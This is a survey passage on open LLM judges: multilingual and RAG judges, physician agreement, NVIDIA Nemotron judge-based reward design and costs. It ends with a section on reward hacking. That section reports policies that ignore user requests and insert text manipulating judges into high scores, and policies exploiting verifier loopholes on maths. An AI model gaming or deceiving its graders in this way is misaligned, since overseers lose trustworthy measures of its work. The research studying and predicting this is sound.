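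The results are less favourable for scoring single responses. On AlignBench, a Chinese test, with no criteria in the prompt, Praetor's scores correlated at 0.68 with the reference scores, compared with 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B, which was not fine-tuned as a judge. CompassJudger (0.57) and the bilingual Auto-J (0.43) did worse than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Judges that reason in many languages

In the broadest effort so far, *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reasoning judges, also called mR3, on 72 languages. They started from over 3 million public examples with known labels, including human preferences and exam questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b judged each example three times, once with the instructions, rubric and reasoning all in English, once with only the reasoning in English, and once with all three in the example's own language. The researchers kept an example only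 if all three verdicts were right and the smaller gpt-oss-20b couldn't solve it reliably in five attempts. From the 441,199 examples that remained, they chose 100,000, mostly hard ones, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them from easiest to hardest.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Indonesian preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
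| mR3 14B | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

The 14B judge slightly outperformed its much larger teacher, but its base model was already close to the teacher's level. Averaged over these three tests and the English RewardBench, training added 1.1 points to Qwen3-14B and 2.7 to Qwen3-4B. Without this training, Qwen3-14B beat M-Prometheus by 9 points on M-RewardBench, so six months after M-Prometheus came out, a newer general model was the better choice for this kind of grading.

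mR3 has a stronger advantage when the reader needs reasons in their own language. Both the original and trained models judged most accurately when they reasoned in English, but reasoning in the other language improved most with training. It ended up more accurate than the untrained models' English reasoning. In a study with 20 native speakers of 12 languages, annotators rated the facts in mR3's reasoning 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3-14B, and its logic 2.67, compared with 2.05.

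### Checking an answer against a document

Many companies' chatbots look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a judge for such systems. It reads a question, a document and an answer, and returns "pass" if the document supports the answer and "fail" if it doesn't. A false answer passes if the document contains the same mistake.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on only 2,400 examples. For half of the examples from each source, they used GPT-4o to change a correct answer slightly so that the document no longer supported it. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning that Lynx learned to reproduce. In one example from their test set, HaluBench, the question is which team kicked the longest field goal in an American football game. The wrong answer is "Rams", whose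 41-yard kick in the report was a yard shorter than the Chiefs' 42-yard kick.

Human annotators checked 200 test examples from four sources and agreed with 94% of the labels. GPT-4o scored 86.5% on the whole test. According to BigDATAwire's *Patronus AI releases Lynx for real time hallucination detection in LLMs*, which carries Patronus AI's announcement, the larger Lynx was 8.3% more accurate than GPT-4o on medical questions from PubMedQA. Fine-tuning improved the 8B model by 13.3%, but according to Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)*, it is still about 3% behind GPT-4o.

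These comparisons favour Lynx because it was trained on other PubMedQA questions, with errors that GPT-4o generated in the same way as those in the test. For this reason, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), which compares several detectors, leaves out Lynx's results on PubMedQA and three other sources.

Small models can do well at this task because the prompt contains the evidence, so they need less knowledge of their own. In *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) report that their fine-tuned 7B detector found more of the unsupported answers in RAGTruth than GPT-4o did. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes another small checker, MiniCheck, as matching GPT-4 after training on synthetic data.

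General models also struggle with difficult cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested prompted models on human-labelled summaries of articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. Llama 3.3 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, where guessing would give 50%, and a majority vote of three models reached 80.7%.

Patronus AI has since retired Lynx as a product and now builds training environments for AI models.

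### Agreement with physicians

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested five general models to choose a judge for the answers of an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Each model made 6,853 decisions about whether responses met medical criteria, and Ren compared these with physicians' decisions. The table's last column is the average of the two columns before it.

| Judge | Overall agreement | When physicians said "met" | When physicians said "not met" | Average |
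|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% |

Overall agreement is misleading here because physicians marked most criteria as met. A program that always answered "met" would agree with physicians more often than three of the five judges do. The averages for the last four models are within 2 points of each other, so these models differ mainly in strictness.

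Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because it passed criteria about as often as the physicians did, and because others can rerun an open model. GPT-5's pass rate was almost 19 points lower than the physicians'. Its strictness could still be an advantage in a safety check, since it caught 82% of the unmet criteria, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-120b.

Fine-tuning on physicians' decisions might teach a judge how strict to be, but Ren didn't test this. Selene Mini did better than its base model on medical data, but Atla trained it as a general judge, so the gain doesn't show whether fine-tuning on physicians' decisions would work.

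### When specialised data is worth the expert labels

Literary translation is the clearest case of a judge trained on specialised data beating a larger general model. The general models had obvious room to improve, and the 80,000 graded translations closely matched the task. On broad multilingual tests, Qwen3-14B already did well, so mR3 improved on it only slightly. To find out how much room a general model has to improve, a team needs labels from people who know the language or field.

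Labels from graduate-level researchers take time to collect. Feng and colleagues asked 20 such researchers to compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from the same model.

At the slower rate, 200 comparisons take about 35 hours. If a judge agrees with 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 points either side. That is precise enough to rule out a bad judge, but often not to choose between two good ones. Narrowing the interval to 1.1 points either side, the size of mR3's average gain over Qwen3-14B, would take about 5,000 comparisons and 880 hours. Testing two judges on the same items usually requires fewer comparisons.

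The labels may also be unreliable. On complex tasks, Feng and colleagues' human annotators gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A second expert can catch some of these errors but doubles the cost of labelling. Dropping cases on which experts disagree makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Ren's agreement figures cover only criteria on which the physicians agreed, so they don't show how the judges handle disputed criteria.

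## How are open judges used as reward sources in post-training?

In post-training, open judges label pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation, choose the best of several samples, or score each response during reinforcement learning. The clearest large-scale case is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family of open-weight models. Its chat training relies on fine-tuned judges, and NVIDIA has published the weights of most of them. These judges have at least 235 billion parameters, far more than the judges of 2023 had.

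### Where the judge comes in

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers sample several responses to each prompt and have the judge grade them before training starts. If four responses get 9, 7, 6 and 3, the first becomes the preferred example and one of the others becomes the rejected one. The policy then trains on these fixed pairs. The judge can be slow because it grades each response only once, but its labels go out of date as the policy improves.

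When a judge selects among sampled answers, the policy trains only on the selected ones. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several answers to each chat prompt from GLM-5, another developer's open-weight model, and had its own judge pick the best one as a fine-tuning example. A simulated user then continued the conversation. NVIDIA left some weaker answers in the earlier turns and trained only on the final answer, which the judge had ranked best, so that the model would learn to recover from a poor start.

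Developers can also select samples after training, which changes no weights. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), several copies of the finished model attempt the same task, then the model itself, rather than a separately trained judge, compares the attempts and submits one. With five attempts per task, this raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 62.7% to 71.9%.

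In reinforcement learning, the judge scores responses throughout training as the policy generates them. This provides feedback on the current policy's responses, but the judge has to grade thousands of them at every step.

### Turning a verdict into a number

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each response. The simplest source is the integer score a pointwise judge writes, but integer scores often tie. If all eight responses to a prompt get a 7, they give GRPO no training signal.

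LMUnit averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which makes ties rarer. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores of 6, 7 and 8 give 7.1, while a second response might get 6.8, even though the judge would write "7" for both. The self-verification in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses the same kind of average, with 20 grades from A to T. It grades two attempts side by side on three criteria, in both orders, and averages the six results for each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between the two averages into a preference. That difference can't exceed 1, so the preference can't exceed about 73%. The preference can be used to rank the attempts, but it shouldn't be read as the judge's confidence.

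A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, so a response's reward is usually its win rate against the other sampled responses. With eight responses, one that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Developers can reduce this number by comparing each response with only one or two others.

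| Method | Judge calls for 8 samples | For 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 16 |
| Compare all pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Arrange the responses in a ring and compare neighbours | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each response with one fixed answer | 8 | 16 |

A rubric with separate requirements gives a number directly, as the share of requirements met. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, add a bonus for meeting all of them. If c is the share met, and a is 1 when the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, the reward is

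r = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

With ten requirements, a response that meets eight gets a reward of 0.53, one that meets nine gets 0.60, and one that meets all ten gets 1.00. Meeting the last remaining requirement adds six times as much reward as meeting any earlier one, so the policy gains most from meeting them all.

### How NVIDIA trained its first Nemotron 3 judge

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the first judge in the series. NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it with GRPO. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

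The training data combine HelpSteer3, the successor to the human-labelled HelpSteer2, with human votes from Chatbot Arena and a synthetic set of safety examples. NVIDIA used only the Arena votes whose licence allows commercial use. Unlike the early open judges, this one writes its own reasoning during training, and its reward depends on how close its numbers come to the labels:

R = −10·I − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_r − g_r|

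Here p₁, p₂ and p_r are the judge's two scores and its ranking, g₁, g₂ and g_r are the corresponding labels, and I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. A judge that writes 5, 3 and 2 gets −2. A judge that prefers the wrong response and writes 2, 4 and 5 gets −7.

NVIDIA also added a copy of every example with the two responses swapped, as JudgeLM did. As training went on, the judge's accuracy rose steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and a private validation set.

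### From comparisons to rewards

NVIDIA then used the judge to train the policy, a model with about 32 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 judge calls per prompt, or 15,360 per step. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one with the next, which takes 16 calls per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Every response appears once in first position and once in second, so any preference the judge has for either position partly cancels out.

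The basic reward is the average of a response's two helpfulness scores. If it gets a 4 in one comparison and a 3 in the other, the reward is 3.5. A win rate would work badly because, with only two opponents, it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Luck matters more in the ring because the judge sees both responses when it scores them, so a mediocre response may look better if both its neighbours are poor.

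When both responses in a comparison get the same helpfulness score s, the ranking r breaks the tie:

- first response: s + (3.5 − r)
- second response: s + (r − 3.5)

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, meaning the first is slightly better, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. A ranking of 1 would change them to 6.5 and 1.5, giving the winner a higher score than a response that scored 5 against its opponent's 1. A consistent judge should rarely combine equal scores with an extreme ranking, but the formula has no safeguard for when this happens.

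#### Controlling length

With this basic reward, responses quickly grew longer during training. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge does not receive. *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this from reward hacking and compares it to how reasoning models use more computation to get better results. But ordinary chat requests seldom need long reasoning, so NVIDIA added a reward for responses that were shorter than the others to the same prompt.

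For a response with reasoning length ℓ, the weight is

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest in the group. The adjustment is half the difference between w and the group's average w. If four responses use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The same calculation applies to the length of the final answer.

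Comparing lengths within a group avoids penalizing the policy for long answers to hard questions. But the reward gap between the shortest and longest responses is always 0.5, whether they differ by 40 tokens or 4,000.

A response gets another 0.5 points if it has the shortest reasoning in its group and another 0.5 if it has the shortest answer, provided its basic reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. A good response that is shortest in both can therefore gain two points over one that is longest in both, which is a large difference when the judge's scores run from 1 to 5. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, length alone determines what the policy learns from that prompt.

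The model's verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy according to NVIDIA.

### How the later judges changed

NVIDIA kept changing the method in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the Ultra and 3.5 releases.

| Model trained | Judge built on | Each response compared with | Reward | Judge in the list of released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
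| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-235B | Its two neighbours | Average helpfulness score | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3-235B | Similar to Nano | Similar to Nano | Yes |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3-235B | All 15 others | As in Nano | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Ultra itself, after fine-tuning | Its neighbours | Overall score | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | The Ultra judge, retrained | One fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B | Mean of the scores for each rubric | No |

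#### Judging by stated principles

The judge for Nemotron 3 Super follows written principles, which NVIDIA used to steer the policy on subjects such as safety and what the model should say about its identity. NVIDIA also added newer human preference data. Training with the judge had been a separate stage for Nano, but for Super it ran throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, alongside tasks such as maths and coding, and again in a final stage of its own.

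Giving the judge principles makes it easier to correct the policy. NVIDIA trained the Ultra chat model in several rounds. After each round, it tested the policy on private chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data aimed at them. It could then change the judge's principles for the next round without retraining the judge.

#### More comparisons, fewer steps

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of judge and the same length control as Nano, but compared every pair of responses to get a more reliable reward. Their final run took only about 30 steps, but at 128 prompts per step it required roughly 460,000 comparisons. A ring would have required about 61,000. They didn't test the two methods against each other, so it is unclear whether the extra comparisons helped.

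They do report the results of an earlier experiment in training with the judge. The table gives scores on the two parts of ArenaHard v2, a chat benchmark.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation from several teachers | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

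The judge helped most with creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The gains are large, but a language model also grades ArenaHard v2 (NVIDIA used GPT-4.1 for Nano), so they don't show how much people would prefer the new answers.

The last row shows that a judge's preferences can reach a model that never trains with the judge. In this kind of distillation, the student writes its own responses, and a teacher model indicates which tokens it would have made more or less likely. One of the three teachers had trained with the judge. Distillation took a third as many steps as the longer judge run, not counting the training of the teachers. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super also learn chat this way from a teacher trained with a judge.

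#### A larger judge, then a cheaper one

The Qwen judge was no longer strong enough for Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA had found that larger policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses more often, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. It therefore built the next judge on Ultra and trained it on more data. When there are several principles, this judge writes two scores and a ranking for each one, then an overall judgment. Only the overall scores count as the reward.

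The judge for Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, reverses that last choice. Its reward is the mean of the separate rubric scores, so the judge no longer sets their weights. NVIDIA also retrained it with a penalty for long reasoning. Instead of using the ring, the judge compares all responses to a prompt with the same answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, so no response benefits from having weak neighbours. However, the comparison may become less informative once the policy writes much better answers than Gemma does.

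The results depend on whether a model or people grade them. On NVIDIA's private chat benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of its comparisons, while Ultra, which is more than four times its size, won 34.3%. In Text Arena, where people vote, Super was rated 1420 ± 12 and Ultra 1426 ± 7 after an adjustment for style. Matching Ultra is a good result for Super, but the human votes don't show the large lead it had with Gemini as the judge.

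### Prompted judges and other pipelines

NVIDIA fine-tunes a judge only for open-ended quality. For tasks closer to checking an answer, it prompts a general model instead. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct graded answers about long documents for both Nano and Cascade 2, gpt-oss-120b scored code repairs for Cascade 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked maths and science answers for Nemotron 3.5 Super. This fits the evidence that current general models rarely disagree when given the correct answer. Other tasks need no judge because a program can verify the output. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from Ai2, has a separate stage for reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards.

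Mehta and Chen, of the data company Surge AI, show what a prompted judge can achieve when experts write the rubrics. They trained Nemotron 3.5 Super further on five sets of tasks, one at a time, and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge for four of them. The judge saw only the final answer or the final state of the software, not the policy's reasoning. For one set, it was also told not to treat a response's claim to have met a requirement as evidence.

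The policies also improved on tests graded by programs, so training did more than raise their scores from the judge. The model trained to follow complex instructions improved from 72.3% to 76.8% on IFBench, and the one trained to use office software improved from 14.8% to 27.5% on AutomationBench. The policy has open weights, but other researchers can repeat the training only while OpenAI offers the judge.

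Generative reward models are also spreading beyond NVIDIA. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with them. The term covers both prompted and fine-tuned judges, so the list doesn't show how common it has become to fine-tune a judge.

None of these pipelines uses Prometheus, JudgeLM or any other small judge trained on GPT-4's critiques. M-Prometheus comes closest, since its developers tested it by having it choose the best of 30 answers, but nobody then trained a model on its choices. Size is one likely reason, given NVIDIA's experience with judges weaker than the policy. Licensing is another, since JudgeLM's developers allow only academic use of their data. Prometheus also gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which would leave many groups of responses tied. NVIDIA's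 later judges do use its basic idea of reasoning in writing and grading against criteria that the user supplies.

### What judging costs during training

A reasoning judge may write more than the policy it grades. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the policy could write up to 15,000 tokens per response and the judge up to 20,000. Judges were also often larger than the policies, as in one pairing of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 9-billion-parameter judge.

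Judging can take much more computation than writing the responses, as a rough estimate for Nemotron 3 Nano shows. The computation for each token depends mainly on how many parameters a model activates, which is about 22 billion for the Qwen judge and 3.2 billion for the policy. If judgments were as long as responses, the ring, which needs one judgment per response, would take about seven times as much computation as writing the responses. Comparing all pairs needs 7.5 judgments per response and would take about 50 times as much. Real judgments may be much shorter, but the estimate shows why NVIDIA penalised long reasoning in its newest judge. NVIDIA also speeds up that judge by having it draft several tokens at once and check them together, and says that the two changes made training substantially faster.

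The judge also competes with the policy for graphics processors (GPUs), which developers usually allocate in one of two ways. They can use all the GPUs to generate responses, then to judge them, then to update the policy, but most GPUs sit nearly idle at the end of each stage while a few long outputs finish. Or they can assign a fixed group of GPUs to each job, but then the judging GPUs are mostly idle until responses arrive, and the training GPUs wait for a full batch of rewards.

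Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves GPUs between the three jobs as demand changes, with each move taking a few seconds. On 128 GPUs, it processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as the first arrangement and 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as the second. In a separate test, the policy reached the same reward and competition maths score in about 30 hours, compared with more than 50 under the two standard arrangements. The judges were all general models without judge training, but a fine-tuned judge of the same size that wrote as much would need the same computation.

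Xie and colleagues' small probe cut judging time much more than total training time, because a faster judge saves time only while the rest of the system is waiting for it.

Calling a judge through an API would cost a moderate amount if its judgments were short. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million output tokens, the 460,000 comparisons for Nemotron-Cascade 2 would cost about $2,300 with 1,000 tokens per judgment, or about $23,000 with 10,000, plus the cost of input tokens.

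## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a fine-tuned judge?

A policy trained against a judge learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including responses the judge rewards by mistake. Its reward keeps rising after its responses have stopped improving, and often while they get worse. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent. In the most thorough test of fine-tuned judges so far, every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked its reward. Policies trained with larger reasoning judges earned high scores from a stronger reference judge, but only by deceiving it.

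### Why optimisation finds a judge's errors

A judge's score reflects a response's real quality plus some error. Training favours the highest-scoring responses, and some of those score highly because of the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

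E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the judge's error is a third of the variance of quality, a response that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Errors of this kind inflate high scores, but a higher score still means a better response on average.

Quality can fall when training pushes responses beyond anything in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may reward length without limit, and the policy's answers become far too long. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments.

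Tracking the effect takes a trusted score for a huge number of responses, which is expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues used a reference judge instead, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised against the small models and recorded both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the reference score followed

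R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting policy's, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave a higher peak. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping earlier. The reference judge was itself a model, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that it shared with the smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model.

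### Non-reasoning and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to fine-tuned judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its labels. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO and a squared-error reward. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

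The researchers then used the judges' expected scores as rewards to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge graded the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge collapsed, whatever the size of the training judge. With larger training judges, the reference scores collapsed later and usually peaked higher first. A developer with a trusted reference judge could stop training at the peak, but the training reward alone doesn't show when to stop.

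The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed much better. The reference scores of policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. The researchers read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that its scores had jumped because it no longer did what users asked and included text that led the judge to rate this as a good response.

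The reference judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low marks to responses crafted to earn a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still missed it.

The behaviour also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% there, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which have a stronger baseline. The two Qwen policies did less well, so the Llama policy's 89.6% may not be typical.

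Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges built on Qwen3-8B, which made training take about six times as long. The non-reasoning judge again led to reward hacking. With the reasoning judge, the Llama policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, again by misleading GPT-4.1. A high Arena-Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that training with a judge worked.

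### Which parts of the training mattered

Liu and colleagues also varied how they trained the scoring judges. They measured agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | Rose, then collapsed |
| The same, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then collapsed |
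| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.799 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 0.860 | Better, but uneven |
| Reasoning, 4B, full training | 0.859 | High, through deception |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 982 tokens, full training | 0.893 | High, through deception |

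The outcome depended on whether the judge had been trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning. The 4B judge that skipped this step agreed with the reference almost as closely, but policies trained against it ended in ordinary reward hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning makes a judge more effective. Another explanation is that a judge that copies the reference's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the copy can fool the original. The outputs they inspected fit this explanation better. For a developer, the result is arguably worse than ordinary reward hacking, because the reference score no longer reveals the problem.

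The reference judge wrote a separate rubric for each instruction. These rubrics raised the untrained 14B model's agreement from 0.417 to 0.609 but didn't stop reward hacking once that model had been fine-tuned. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't stop it either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for scalar models.

Qwen3-4B had similar trouble when the researchers only prompted it to reason and grade, so fine-tuning wasn't the source of the problem. Policies trained against the prompted model soon received high rewards from it, but their scores from the reference judge improved very little.

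### When the right answer is known

Maths problems allow a more direct test because a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths, using prompted judges that saw the solution but no reference answer. The table shows the 0.5B policy's results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

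| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

The judges accepted more answers in every case, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The flat accuracy under Qwen2.5-7B may not be due to the judge, because the smaller policy barely improved even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. The larger 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points with that reward but had no detectable gain with any judge.

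The undetected mistakes could be simple. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how easily they were fooled. Wang also tested whether hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, so the judge's quality seemed to matter more than the gap. NVIDIA had found more exploitation when the judge was weaker than the policy, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy.

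Training against a fine-tuned judge can make a model worse even when the judge has the right answer to compare with. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy on problems whose answers are complicated expressions, such as matrices and piecewise functions. The policy's average score fell from 13.3 to 9.5 with a fine-tuned 1.5B verifier as the judge, but rose to 31.8 with gpt-oss-120b. On problems with simpler answers, the two judges gave almost the same result (29.9 and 30.5). The paper doesn't establish whether the policy exploited the verifier or merely learned from its wrong verdicts.

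### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws, but training can only reinforce one that the policy happens to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first flaw a policy will exploit from a simple product:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Their runs had 256 responses per step. If a pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, it produces about 6 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time produces only about 2.

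In the main experiment, 12 runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where GRPO's extra weight for rare successes made an accepted bad answer count about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems.

Fine-tuning a verifier did not consistently make it easier or harder to exploit. Policies exploited one fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited its base model in only one of three, even though the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate. No policy exploited xVerify, a 0.5B model built to check answers, which almost never accepted the exploit patterns. These results come from one 1.5B maths policy, and the researchers had to add the patterns to its fine-tuning data because it almost never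 produced them by itself.

The method takes few resources and lets developers check for flaws before training, but fixing those flaws one at a time may not help much. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another, only 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the first in the original run.

### Retraining the judge

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on the responses that it will have to grade. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this repeatedly. For reinforcement learning, their reference score follows d(α − β log d). If developers split the same training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

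R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less. The paper calculates this by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round, but doesn't test it.

Aggarwal and colleagues provide experimental evidence for a single round. They trained Qwen3-32B as a judge on 18,774 labelled responses to maths problems, then used it to train a 1.7B policy. The judges differed only in the source of these responses.

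| Judge | Policy's average on five maths contests |
|---|---|
| No training of the policy | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses | 41.1 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | 40.4 |
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 |

Judge training helped only when the responses came from the policy itself. Most of that judge's advantage over the prompted judge comes from one of the five contests, and without it the advantage shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3. Its lead over the other two trained judges is still about 1.3 points without that contest. The judge also has to be strong enough. When the researchers trained a 1.7B judge on its own responses, the policy did slightly worse than with the untrained version (37.8 against 38.8).

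In this experiment, the researchers trained the judge only once, on responses from the starting policy, so its training didn't include anything the policy learned to do later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that retraining prevents reward hacking. For open-ended tasks, the researchers tested a prompted judge and left it to future work to train one on the policy's own responses. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* trains its judge throughout and describes this as key to its success, but it has human-written or otherwise trusted answers to compare responses with.

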